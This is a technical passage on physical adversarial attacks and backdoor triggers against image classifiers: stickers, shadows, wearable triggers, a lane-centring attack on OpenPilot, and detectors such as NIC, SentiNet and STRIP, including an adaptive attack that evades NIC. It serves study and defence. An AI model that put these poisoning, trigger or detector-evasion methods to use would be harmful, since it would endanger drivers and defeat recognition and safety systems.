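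A stamp's size in pixels is also misleading. A 3 × 3 stamp covers 0.9 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.02 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture, 49 times less. Even the 7 × 7 stamp on ImageNet covers only a ninth as much of the picture as the 3 × 3 stamp on CIFAR-10. The number of classes also has an effect. With the same stamp, the BadNets attack fell from 72.4 per cent on ten classes to 64.5 per cent on a hundred.

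Using the same settings for every attack also favours some attacks over others. A reflection squeezed into nine pixels no longer looks like a reflection, so its result of 52.1 per cent is little guide to how the attack performs as designed. When Pang and colleagues enlarged the trigger to 5 × 5 pixels, the reflection attack gained over 30 per cent, more than any other. The comparison is good evidence of how attacks respond to size and transparency, but weaker evidence of which attack is best in its intended form.

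The meaning of "transparency" also needs checking. *TrojanZoo* prints a formula that multiplies the pattern by α, so raising α should strengthen the trigger, but in the results it weakens it. In the experiments, α is evidently the weight of the original picture, which makes the 80 per cent setting a mask value of 0.2 in the formula used here. Using the printed formula at that setting would produce a trigger four times as strong as the one in the table. Publishing the mask and pattern as arrays, with a few stamped pictures, removes the ambiguity.

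## Making the changes realistic

The lighting, dirt and occlusion changes described so far are made by simple arithmetic on a stored image, and real cameras rarely produce exactly the same results. A network can therefore fail on images that would never occur in practice, or handle them correctly and still fail when the lens is dirty. Researchers have made the changes more realistic by measuring what cameras record and by putting real stickers, shadows and objects in front of cameras.

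### Light multiplies

Halving the light on a scene halves the light that each surface reflects to the camera. Bright surfaces therefore lose more light than dark ones, whereas the simple lighting change subtracts the same amount from every pixel. The table compares the two effects for three pixels on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Change | Black tyre | Grey road | White sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 100 | 200 |
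| Subtract 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Add 50 | 70 | 150 | 250 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 30 | 150 | 255 |

Subtracting 50 from every pixel value and halving every pixel value both darken a road from 100 to 50. If a sign was twice as bright as the road, halving keeps that ratio, but subtraction makes the sign three times as bright as the road. Subtraction also turns everything below 50 black. Adding 50 to brighten the image turns a black tyre grey, which looks more like haze than stronger light.

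The last row shows saturation. Multiplying 200 by 1.5 gives 300, but the file can't hold more than 255. Every surface above 170 turns the same white, and darkening the picture afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail.

Even multiplication is only an approximation, because stored pixel values aren't proportional to light. Cameras usually apply a curve close to value = light^(1/2.2), which leaves more steps for dark tones. Halving the light then multiplies the stored values by about 0.73. Multiplying them by 0.5 simulates a scene with only 22 per cent of the light. Many cameras also respond to dusk with a longer exposure or more amplification, so the picture keeps its brightness but gains motion blur or noise, neither of which a brightness grid tests.

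Real light also varies across the picture. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of shadows in 400 photographs, using the LAB colour format, which stores lightness in one channel (L) and colour in the other two (A and B). On average, L inside a shadow was 0.43 times its value outside, while A and B were 0.99 and 0.90 times theirs. A shadow can therefore be approximated by multiplying L inside one region by a factor that varies with the light source, the material and the camera.

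### Dirt on a lens is out of focus

Dirt on a lens sits far too close to the camera to be in focus. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small opaque dots on transparent film, put the film over a lens and compared photographs taken with and without it. Each dot appeared as a large, translucent blur. They describe it with the stamp formula given earlier, using a mask that fades with the distance D from the dot's centre:

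m = m_max · exp(−(D²/r²)^β)

Here m_max is the opacity at the centre, r is the radius and β sets how sharply the opacity falls off at the edge. In one of their illustrations, m_max is 0.3, r is 40 pixels and β is 1. A black dot with these settings lowers a pixel of value 200 to 140 at the centre, to 178 at 40 pixels from the centre and to 199 at 80 pixels.

Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot made the blur fainter but no smaller. Nothing on this camera's lens could have produced the tiny dark squares that DeepXplore uses to simulate dirt. A sharp speck of 5 × 5 pixels looks more like dirt on the sign itself. A blur with a radius of 40 pixels covers a tenth of a 224 × 224 picture.

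Li and colleagues used these measurements to define their permitted set. They fitted opacity, radius and edge to 50 real dots, fixed those values, and let the search vary only each dot's position and its colour, which had to be one of ten printable ones. A search without these limits fooled the classifier on 83 per cent of street-sign pictures, but its pattern was too opaque and used colours that no printer could put on transparent film.

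A sticker with six printable dots, placed over the camera lens, was designed to make a standard ImageNet classifier give one chosen wrong answer for every object of a class. The test videos showed real objects filmed through the sticker from many angles, with 1,000 frames per video.

| Object and intended answer | Intended answer | Correct | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, "mouse" | 54.8% | 27.1% | 18.1% |
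| Keyboard, "space bar" | 52.2% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Street sign, "guitar pick" | 60.5% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Street sign, "envelope" | 52.5% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug, "candle" | 42.7% | 33.0% | 24.3% |

The average success rate is 52 per cent. The abstract reports 49.6 per cent for physically realisable attacks, but this figure comes from a simulation with ten dots. In the simulation with six dots, "mouse" succeeded on 36 per cent of ImageNet's keyboard pictures. The higher rate in the video doesn't show that real stickers work better, because the video presumably shows one keyboard and the test set has many.

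The results table has no row for a clean lens or for six dots in random positions. How often the classifier gave the intended answer suggests that the pattern matters, since random dirt would be unlikely to make it label most frames as a guitar pick. But the "other" errors could come from any blur of this strength.

Later work has used other materials on or near the lens. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes stickers printed with patterns that look like raindrops, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a coloured film held between the lens and the object. The 2022 survey also covers an attack that fools a classifier when images are processed by one camera's chip but not when they are processed by other cameras' chips. It is therefore best to test a product with pictures taken by its own camera.

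### Stickers and shadows on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) printed stickers for real road signs. To find a pattern that works from many viewpoints, they averaged the loss over photographs of the sign at different distances and angles, and over artificial crops and brightness changes. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

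They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees off centre. They counted the attack as successful in a photograph only if the network recognised the clean sign from the same position. In the drive-by test, a car approached the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, and the network classified every tenth video frame.

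| Altered sign | Network trained on | Photographs with the intended answer | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, whole face reprinted | US signs | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | US signs | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, stickers shaped like graffiti | US signs | 10 of 15 | – |
| Right-turn sign, arrow reprinted | US signs | 11 of 15 | – |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | German signs | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

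The often-quoted success rate of 100 per cent is thus based on 15 photographs. Even if these were independent samples, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate of 82 per cent. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the search. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of cases on the US network and a wrong answer of any kind in 90 per cent. On the German network, the figures were 60 and 100 per cent.

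Cropping matters because a car first has to find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that detectors which locate and label signs in one step still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved method that does fool a detector. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) simplifies the attack to plain black or white stickers in the same place on every street sign, so an attacker doesn't need a separate design for each one.

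A shadow can change a sign's appearance without anyone touching the sign. Zhong and colleagues searched for triangular shadows that make a network misclassify a sign, using the network's scores but not its weights. In simulation, with the average shadow factor of 0.43, they found a shadow that worked on 98.2 per cent of US test signs and 90.5 per cent of German ones. With a weaker shadow, at a factor of 0.70, the rates fell to 72.7 and 66.7 per cent. They had removed signs that were already dark or shaded, so these rates apply to well-lit signs.

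Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues held up cardboard to cast a shadow on a real 25-mph sign and filmed it while approaching. The network misread the sign in all 220 frames, and in 95.9 per cent of them it read "35". In a dark stairwell, they used a torch instead of the sun and filmed 100 frames of each of four signs. The network misread between 95 and 100 per cent of the frames. They drew the box around the sign by hand in every outdoor frame, so the outdoor test didn't include finding the sign.

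The attack needs one strong light source, because shadows are too faint under several lamps or an overcast sky. In a simulation of the sun's movement over eight signs, a fixed piece of cardboard kept the network misclassifying them for between dozens of seconds and several minutes. Branches and poles also cast shadows on signs. Photographs of signs at different times of day would show how often these natural shadows have the same effect, which can't be learned from a search that finds a harmful triangle on nearly every sign.

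### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker can use an object that people already wear as a trigger. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven such objects, indoors and outdoors, and collected 3,205 pictures. They trained three face-recognition networks on these ten people. A quarter of the training pictures showed someone wearing the trigger and were labeled as the target person. The table gives the attack's success rate, averaged over all ten people as targets.

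| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Wenger and colleagues say in their introduction that the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with every object except the earrings, but white tape fell short of that on DenseNet. Earrings were also the easiest trigger to notice by checking accuracy on clean images, which fell to 63 per cent on DenseNet. They explain that face-recognition networks respond mainly to the middle of the face and much less to the edge, where earrings hang. An attacker can put a digital stamp anywhere, so it doesn't have this limit.

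A quarter of the training data is a lot for an attacker to control, although 15 per cent was enough for some objects. The model also had to tell apart only ten people, rather than thousands. In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues digitally added pictures of the objects to the training photographs, and the real objects still set off the trojan, so an attacker doesn't need to photograph the victims wearing the objects.

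Not every digital trigger works this well in the physical world. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that a trigger whose position and appearance are fixed in training works far less well if either changes in use, as happens when a camera photographs it from a new angle. Wenger and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks on pictures that showed the objects from many angles and were rotated and shifted at random. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, note that collecting real photographs takes a lot of work. They propose digital triggers that look like ordinary objects, so that someone can later place the real object in the scene. The only direct way to check that a digitally planted trigger works outside the computer is to photograph scenes with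 the real object, even if only a few dozen.

### From one frame to a moving car

An error in one frame rarely moves a car far. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring system that owners can add to more than 80 car models. It finds the lane lines in the camera picture and steers to stay between them. OpenPilot can turn the steering by at most 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second, so a single misread frame changes the angle by no more than 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 miles per hour, that moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres.

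An attack has to keep working as the car drifts and the camera's view changes. Sato and colleagues designed a road patch with grey stains that imitate dirt, and computed the stains by predicting how the car would move over the patch. The patch was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. It left the real lane lines visible, and the stains had to be darker than the lines. The attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. No single experiment tested the whole process, from a printed patch to a moving car.

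| Test | Real parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Road video, with the patch added digitally | Car left its lane in 97.5 to 100% of scenarios, after 0.9 seconds on average |
| Printed road at 1:12 scale | Patch, camera and lamps | System steered 24.5° left, against a planned 23.4°; without the patch, 0.9° right |
| Driving simulator | OpenPilot's software | Collision from all 18 starting positions in both road scenes |
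| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | Car, warning system, brakes and cardboard obstacles; the team fed false lane lines into the software | 10 of 10 runs hit the boxes; none of 10 without the attack |

The Camry's collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its emergency brake never engaged. The evidence for each link is good, but Sato and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drove a real car over a real patch.

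Road-sign recognition has a different form of protection against attacks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 on an empty rooftop car park. They used three published sticker attacks that aim to make a stop sign or a 25-mph sign undetectable, each computed on two public networks. With the signs that each car can read, this gave 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times.

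The car missed the sign every time in two of the 30 combinations and recognised it every time in the other 28, so the attacks had a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against networks other than the one used to compute the stickers. The published rates didn't predict which attack would work. The method with a reported rate of 89.8 per cent failed on every car, while a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, with a reported rate of 18.9 per cent, was one of the two that succeeded. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model.

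*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. This shows that one system has the weakness, but the results from the four cars show that it predicts little about another manufacturer's system.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and these three still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during every moment of the approach long enough for the car to store the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If the approach has m such moments and the attack succeeds in them with probabilities f₁ to f_m, the chances for the whole approach are

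hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If a hiding attack has a probability of 0.8 of working in each of five moments, it succeeds in 33 per cent of approaches. A false sign with a probability of 0.2 of appearing in each moment appears in 67 per cent of approaches. The sign-hiding version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had an average success per frame of 56.8 per cent on the network used to compute them, but the formula gives 6.6 per cent for a whole approach. The stickers worked on all frames at 25 to 30 metres but on only 10 per cent at 5 to 10 metres, where a car has a good view of the sign.

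Memory can't fully explain the low success rate. The one car without it recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, and the only car that any attack fooled has it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

The formula also treats the moments as independent, but they are hardly independent when the same sticker stays in view. If a sticker that works in one moment tends to work in the next, the product underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed. If success in one moment guaranteed success in the rest, the 33 per cent in the example would be 80 per cent.

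Another limitation is that the rooftop tests were run at 5 miles per hour, which may understate the risk on a road. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 miles per hour. By the same formula, an attack that hides the sign in 90 per cent of one-second intervals succeeds in 9 per cent of approaches at the test speed and 71 per cent at the higher speed.

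Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, but tested only one model from each of four of those brands. They also did not test attacks that turn one sign into another, as the shadows and Eykholt and colleagues' first stickers do. The effect of such attacks would depend on whether a car lets a later reading overwrite an earlier one.

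### Colour shifts and generated edits

Some researchers try to make realistic changes without a camera. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) convert a picture into hue, saturation and brightness, then shift the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another. They leave brightness unchanged, which preserves the outlines. The object classifier VGG16 correctly classified only 5.7 per cent of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

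Shifting the hue of a whole image leaves objects recognisable but gives them the wrong colours, such as a blue frog. Coloured light has a different effect. A yellow lamp weakens the blue channel of every surface, so it can make a blue car look dark grey, but it can't turn blue cars red and red cars green at the same time. A hue shift is closer to repainting everything in the scene, so it's a fair test of whether a network relies too much on colour but a poor test of whether it works under street lamps. It can also change the correct label, because a lemon shifted towards green may be a lime.

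The diffusion-model edits of Chen and colleagues (2023) and of successors such as *ScoreAdv* tend to have plausible shadows and surfaces because the generator has learned from real photographs. But an edit need not match any physical cause, so a tester can't judge how likely the change is to occur in practice. The edits are still useful for discovering kinds of errors that nobody thought to test for, and a tester can then look for a physical cause and photograph it.

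*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) changes the lighting digitally but describes it with physical parameters. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The attack models the light as several point lamps and searches for lamp settings that mislead the model while the picture still looks natural. It substantially lowered the performance of models such as LLaVA-1.6. The lamps light the scene unevenly, unlike a uniform brightness change, and someone with a dark room could set up a similar arrangement. The search uses computed pictures, so the errors would still need to be confirmed with photographs.

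### Asking people what they see

A realistic change can still make an image hard for people to recognize, and the researchers above rarely tested this with human viewers. Eykholt et al., Zhong et al. and Li et al. call their changes inconspicuous or stealthy but report no such test. A stop sign with four stickers is still clearly a stop sign, but people may be less sure how to read a speed-limit sign with a heavy shadow over a digit.

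Sato and colleagues did ask people, but about suspicion rather than labels. They showed 100 participants the road from the driver's seat and asked whether they would take over the steering. At 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, fewer than 15 per cent said yes for the two fainter versions of the stained patch, about as many as for a clean patch. The clean patch served as a control, to separate reactions to the stains from reactions to the presence of any patch.

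To check labels, a tester can show each rater one version of each scene, mix altered and original pictures, and ask what object each picture shows. Offering the network's wrong answer as a hint would bias the result. The tester must also decide beforehand how many raters must agree. The 2018 contest for unrestricted attacks required every judge to agree, whereas Fazlija and colleagues accept the most common answer.

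A stricter threshold also rejects more good pictures. Suppose five people label each picture, each is right with a probability of 0.9, and a picture passes if at least four give the right label. Then 8 per cent of clear pictures fail by chance, and 41 per cent fail if all five must be right. The share of altered pictures that keep their label is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for the originals.

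A third group of pictures should contain random changes of the same strength. For dirt, the pictures have the same number of specks, of the same size and darkness, in random places. For a shadow, the tester moves a triangle of the same area and darkness around the sign. The tester then compares the network's and the raters' errors on all three groups.

| Network's errors | Raters' errors | Likely explanation |
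|---|---|---|
| High only for the optimised change | Low for all groups | The attack exploits a specific weakness |
| High for the optimised and random changes | Low for all groups | The network handles this kind of change badly, and no attacker is needed |
| High only for the optimised change | High only for the optimised change | The search has hidden or altered the object |
| High for the optimised and random changes | High for both | The permitted range is too wide |

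Gu and colleagues ran a partial control of this kind by showing their yellow square to a network without a trojan. Sato and colleagues ran another by comparing their stains with solid white lines drawn across the same area of road, trying every line position on a grid. When the area was 12 metres long, the most effective line drove the car out of its lane in 2.5 per cent of scenarios, and the stains did so in 66 per cent. At 36 metres, the line succeeded in 54 per cent and the stains in 100 per cent, so a large enough area of false markings is dangerous even without a computed pattern.

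Fazlija and colleagues measured how noticeable digital edits are in a larger study, with 346 participants. They tested six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models, and people could distinguish the results of all six from unaltered photographs. The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a cheaper substitute for human raters, but it consistently detected the alterations for only four of the attacks. The human results count against claims that such pictures pass for real photographs. The pictures may still be useful for testing a network, because an edit that people notice can leave the correct label unchanged.

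## Detecting altered images while the network runs

A detector checks each image as it reaches the network and raises an alarm if the image looks abnormal. It leaves the network unchanged, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. An alarm doesn't supply the correct label, and the system's operator has to decide how to respond, such as by asking a driver to take over. A detector's detection rate is the share of altered images that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that do.

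Ma and colleagues designed NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking), which to their knowledge was the first attempt to detect content-based attacks. They took the idea from ordinary software, where programmers insert checks that stop a program if a value leaves its expected range. Nobody can write such checks by hand for a neural network, so NIC learns from ordinary images what each layer normally produces.

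### How NIC works

A layer's activations are the numbers that its neurons output for one image. Setting up NIC requires access to these numbers and a stock of ordinary images, but no altered ones:

1. Run the ordinary images through the network and record the activations of every layer.
2. For each layer, fit a one-class support vector machine to the recorded activations. This model is the layer's value invariant.
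3. For each layer, build a small classifier. Keep the network up to that layer, freeze its weights, attach a new softmax layer and train only the new layer to predict the class.
4. Run the ordinary images through the small classifiers. For each pair of successive layers, join the two lists of class scores and fit another one-class support vector machine. This model is the pair's provenance invariant.
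5. For a new image, compute how well it fits each invariant. A final one-class support vector machine combines these scores and decides whether to raise an alarm.

An ordinary support vector machine finds a boundary between two groups of examples, while the one-class version is trained only on normal examples and finds a boundary around them. On MNIST, a one-class version limited to straight boundaries detected only 34 per cent of dirt images and 45 per cent of rectangle images, but one whose boundary could curve around clusters detected all of both.

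The provenance invariants use class scores because the activations are too numerous. One layer in the tested networks had 802,816 neurons, so two layers of that size would give about 1.6 million numbers per image. With ten classes, the two lists of scores contain 20 numbers in total.

Ma and colleagues illustrate these invariants with a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer responds to features such as fur, teeth and wings, and the next layer to whether the animal has two wings or four legs. The early layer's classifier may predict "bat" and the next layer's classifier "bird", since both animals have wings. A change from "dog" to "bird" is very unlikely for an ordinary picture, so it violates the provenance invariant.

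The stamped photographs that the trojaned VGG-Face network identified as the actor A.J. Buckley show such a violation. For an ordinary photograph of Mark Pellegrino, the small classifiers for layers 17 and 18 typically give Pellegrino scores of 0.89 and 0.90. With the stamp added, the layer 17 classifier still gave Pellegrino 0.87, but the layer 18 classifier gave Buckley 0.93. The identification also changed to Buckley between these two layers for stamped photographs of Steven Weber and Carmine Giovinazzo. A stamped image produces much the same activations as the plain one up to the layer where the attacker altered the network, and the identification changes abruptly at that layer. The activations of layer 18 were also far outside their normal range.

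NIC added less than 10 per cent to the running time on small images and 18 to 28 per cent on ImageNet. Much of the work can run in parallel with the network, because the detector reuses activations the network computes anyway.

### Detection of content-based changes

Ma and colleagues tested 100 altered images for each combination of attack and network.

| Pictures | Networks | Changes | Detected | False alarms |
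|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | Dirt, lighting, rectangle | 100% in all nine cases | 2.5 to 3.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet50, VGG16, VGG19 | Dirt, lighting, rectangle | 100% in all nine cases | 13.8 to 15.9% |
| MNIST digits | Two trojaned digit networks | Trigger | 100% in both cases | 2.5 and 3.7% |
| Faces | One trojaned VGG network | Trigger | 100% | 2.4% |

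If a detector catches all 100 altered images in a test, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true detection rate is at least about 97 per cent, so about three altered images in a hundred could still get through. A detector that catches a share p of such images catches 100 in a row with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 4.8 per cent for p = 0.97.

Even this bound applies only to images made the same way as the test images. The dirt, lighting and rectangle images came from the published collection of DeepXplore, whose search rewards the activation of new neurons. Ma and colleagues point out that this often produces large violations of the invariants, so the detector may be responding partly to a side effect of the search. DeepXplore gave this reward a low weight, so the side effect could be small, but the test can't separate it from the effect of the dirt or the lighting. Images from a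 brightness grid, or photographs taken through a dirty lens, would avoid the problem.

The false-alarm rates were measured on unaltered test images. On a road, the network will classify many darker-than-usual pictures correctly, but their activations may still be unusual. A detector that raises an alarm for every picture taken at dusk is of little use. A tester can check for this by darkening each image only as far as the network's answer stays correct, then counting the alarms. The same check works for specks and rectangles that leave the answer correct.

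### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches every attack but also flags 15.2 per cent of ordinary images, as NIC did with VGG19 on ImageNet. For every 1,000 images, it then raises one true alarm and about 152 false ones (999 × 0.152), so only about 1 alarm in 153 is real. At the 2.4 per cent false-alarm rate measured on faces, there are still about 24 false alarms for each true one.

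At the ImageNet false alarm rate, a detector checking 30 camera frames per second would raise between four and five false alarms per second. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it might seem, because successive frames show nearly the same scene and will often cause the same false alarm.

If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.1 per cent for half of all alarms to be real. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector meets this limit, testers need to run it on about 3,000 independent ordinary images without a single alarm.

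In their comparison of NIC with other detectors, Ma and colleagues list a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent for VGG19 on ImageNet instead of 15.2 per cent. The lower rate would mean 25 false alarms for each true one. It may be a copying error, because it is identical to the rate for the digit networks LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, so a buyer should plan with the higher rate.

### Where the other detectors fail

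Ma and colleagues compared NIC with three kinds of detector and also tested NIC's two kinds of invariant separately. The columns for dirt, lighting and rectangles give detection rates with VGG19 on ImageNet.

| Detector | Dirt | Lighting | Rectangle | Trigger on faces | False alarms on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 89% | 40% | 82% | 67% | 3.9% |
| Denoiser | 88% | 69% | 100% | 80% | 6.2% |
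| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 83% | 89% | 91% | 75% | 9.6% |
| NIC, value invariants only | 43% | 100% | 93% | 46% | 1.0% |
| NIC, provenance invariants only | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| NIC, both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.5 or 15.2% |

Feature squeezing makes simplified copies of the image, for example with fewer colour levels or with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. It raises an alarm if the network's scores for a copy differ too much from those for the original. This works when the attack depends on fine detail that the simplification removes. Suppose the copy has only eight brightness levels, about 36 steps apart. A pixel of value 100 becomes 109, with or without 4 steps of added noise. If the attacker instead brightens the pixel to 150, it becomes 146, so most of the brightening remains. Smoothing doesn't remove it either, because the neighbouring pixels are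 brighter too. The network therefore tends to make the same mistake on both versions, so the method raises no alarm. Feature squeezing was just as weak against lighting on digits, where it caught 39 to 41 per cent of the altered images.

A denoiser is a network trained to remove an attacker's changes from an image. It removes faint noise well but may leave specks of dirt behind. After a lighting change, the denoisers often removed parts of the real object, probably because their training images contained few such colours. On MNIST digits, however, the denoiser detected every image altered with dirt, lighting or rectangles, so testing on MNIST alone would not have revealed these failures.

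Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an image's activations lie relative to those of its k nearest ordinary neighbours. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to these neighbours in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −1 / (the average of ln(r_i / r_k))

For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms average −0.69 and the LID is 1.4. For distances 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is −0.14 and the LID is 7.1. A high LID means the closest ordinary images are nearly as far away as the other neighbours, which is typical of an adversarial example. Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker results on ImageNet to its varied photographs, which lie far apart even when unaltered.

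The value invariants missed more than half of the dirt images because a few specks change only some of the activations in each layer, and the layer as a whole still looks normal. The provenance invariants caught 97 per cent of these images because the specks changed the class predicted from one layer to the next.

On their own, the provenance invariants caught at least 95 per cent of each type of content-based change at a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent on ImageNet. If the full detector's false-alarm rate is 15.2 per cent, adding the value invariants raises the detection rate by at most 5 percentage points but produces about ten times as many false alarms. Someone worried mainly about dirt, shade and stamps might therefore do better without them. The value invariants matter more against norm-bounded noise, where many small changes add up in the early layers.

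### An attacker who knows about NIC

To test NIC against an adaptive attack, Ma and colleagues extended the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The extended attack searches for an image that the network misclassifies but whose pixels, activations in every layer, and scores from the small classifiers stay close to those of the original. The defence used three detectors that voted on each image. Each was trained on activations that had been multiplied by random factors and then rounded, which leaves the attacker without a usable gradient.

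A constant in the attack balances fooling the network against keeping the changes small. When the constant was limited to between 0.001 and 1,000,000, a range taken from earlier work, the attack failed on every image. Without that limit, it succeeded on 97 per cent of images for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A real attacker has no reason to stay within the range, so the 97 per cent result is more relevant. Ma and colleagues state in their conference slides that NIC is still vulnerable to such attacks.

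NIC did make the attack slower and the changes to the images larger. Finding an image took about 1 second without a detector, 420 seconds with one and 1,200 seconds with three. The average L2 distance on MNIST was 3.98, compared with 2.80 for a similar attack on feature squeezing. Many of the resulting digits were unreadable, so the success rate would be lower if it counted only images that keep their label. Brightening every pixel of a digit by 0.14 gives about the same L2 distance and leaves it legible, so the distance alone doesn't explain why the digits were unreadable.

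The attack may also have been harder to carry out than necessary. It is designed to produce a wrong answer while pulling the activations towards those of the original image, which the network classifies correctly, and these two aims conflict in the last layers. An attacker only needs activations that look normal, so to make the network read a 7 as a 1, it would be more natural to pull them towards those of an ordinary 1.

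The more serious gap for content-based attacks is that this test was limited to changes with a small L2 distance. It did not include a search for lighting, dirt or rectangles that fool the network without raising an alarm. The 100 per cent detection rates were measured on images made without knowledge of NIC.

For lighting, a tester can close this gap without an optimiser by running the network and the detector on every brightness shift and counting the images for which at least one shift produces a wrong answer and no alarm. For a rectangle, the tester can use the attack described above with one change, setting the gradient to zero outside the rectangle. For dirt, the tester can rank possible specks by their effect on both the correct class's score and the detector's score.

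A trojan attacker has a further advantage because NIC learns what is normal from the finished network. An attacker who trains that network can train it to produce ordinary activations for stamped images. Pang and colleagues' comparison included such an attack, a trojan trained to hide in the inner layers. NIC's adaptive test changed only the images, not the network's weights.

### SentiNet

NIC makes no assumption about the shape of the change. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) instead relies on the fact that many physical attacks occupy a small connected region, and that the same region works on almost any picture. A typical stamp and a printed adversarial patch have both properties.

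SentiNet first looks for the region with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the gradients in a network's last layers to compute which parts of an image support a given class. It keeps every part that scores above 15 per cent of the maximum as a mask, which may cover both the stamp and the face it is stuck on. To separate the two, SentiNet divides the image into segments, has the network classify each one, and takes the two classes predicted with the most confidence, excluding the original answer. It then subtracts the areas that support these classes from the mask, leaving mostly the stamp.

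SentiNet pastes the suspicious region of an image onto a set of ordinary images and counts how many the network then assigns to the suspicious image's class. A large harmless region can also cause errors by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet fills the same region with noise, pastes it again and measures the network's confidence. If the original contents change most answers while the noise leaves the network confident, the contents are responsible and the region is probably an attack. SentiNet sets the boundary between attacks and harmless regions with a one-class classifier fitted to these two measurements for ordinary images.

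Chou and colleagues report that their system detected 96.22 per cent of attacks and accepted 95.36 per cent of ordinary images, averaged over poisoned networks, trojaned networks and adversarial patches. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, these rates produce about 48 false alarms for each attack detected. They also tried seven adaptive attacks against separate parts of the system. They argue that an attacker who makes the altered region less conspicuous to Grad-CAM also makes the attack fail on most images.

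That argument holds only if the region is small. A pattern spread over the whole picture has no separate region to cut out, and a large region covers so much of the test images that its noise-filled copy also disrupts the network. *STRIP*, which introduces another trigger detector, cites the translucent Hello Kitty cartoon as an example of a trigger that SentiNet tends to miss.

### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does not require the trigger to be small, but still assumes that it works on any picture. The method blends each incoming image with many ordinary ones and checks the network's scores. Blending a clean handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 should make the prediction uncertain. If the 8 carries a working trigger, the network predicts the attacker's answer with high confidence for every blend.

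With N blended images and M classes, the detector computes the average entropy

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_ni log₂ y_ni

where y_ni is the score of class i for blend n. If the network divides its score equally between two classes, that blend contributes 1 bit. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 contribute only 0.08 bits. An image whose H is below a threshold raises an alarm.

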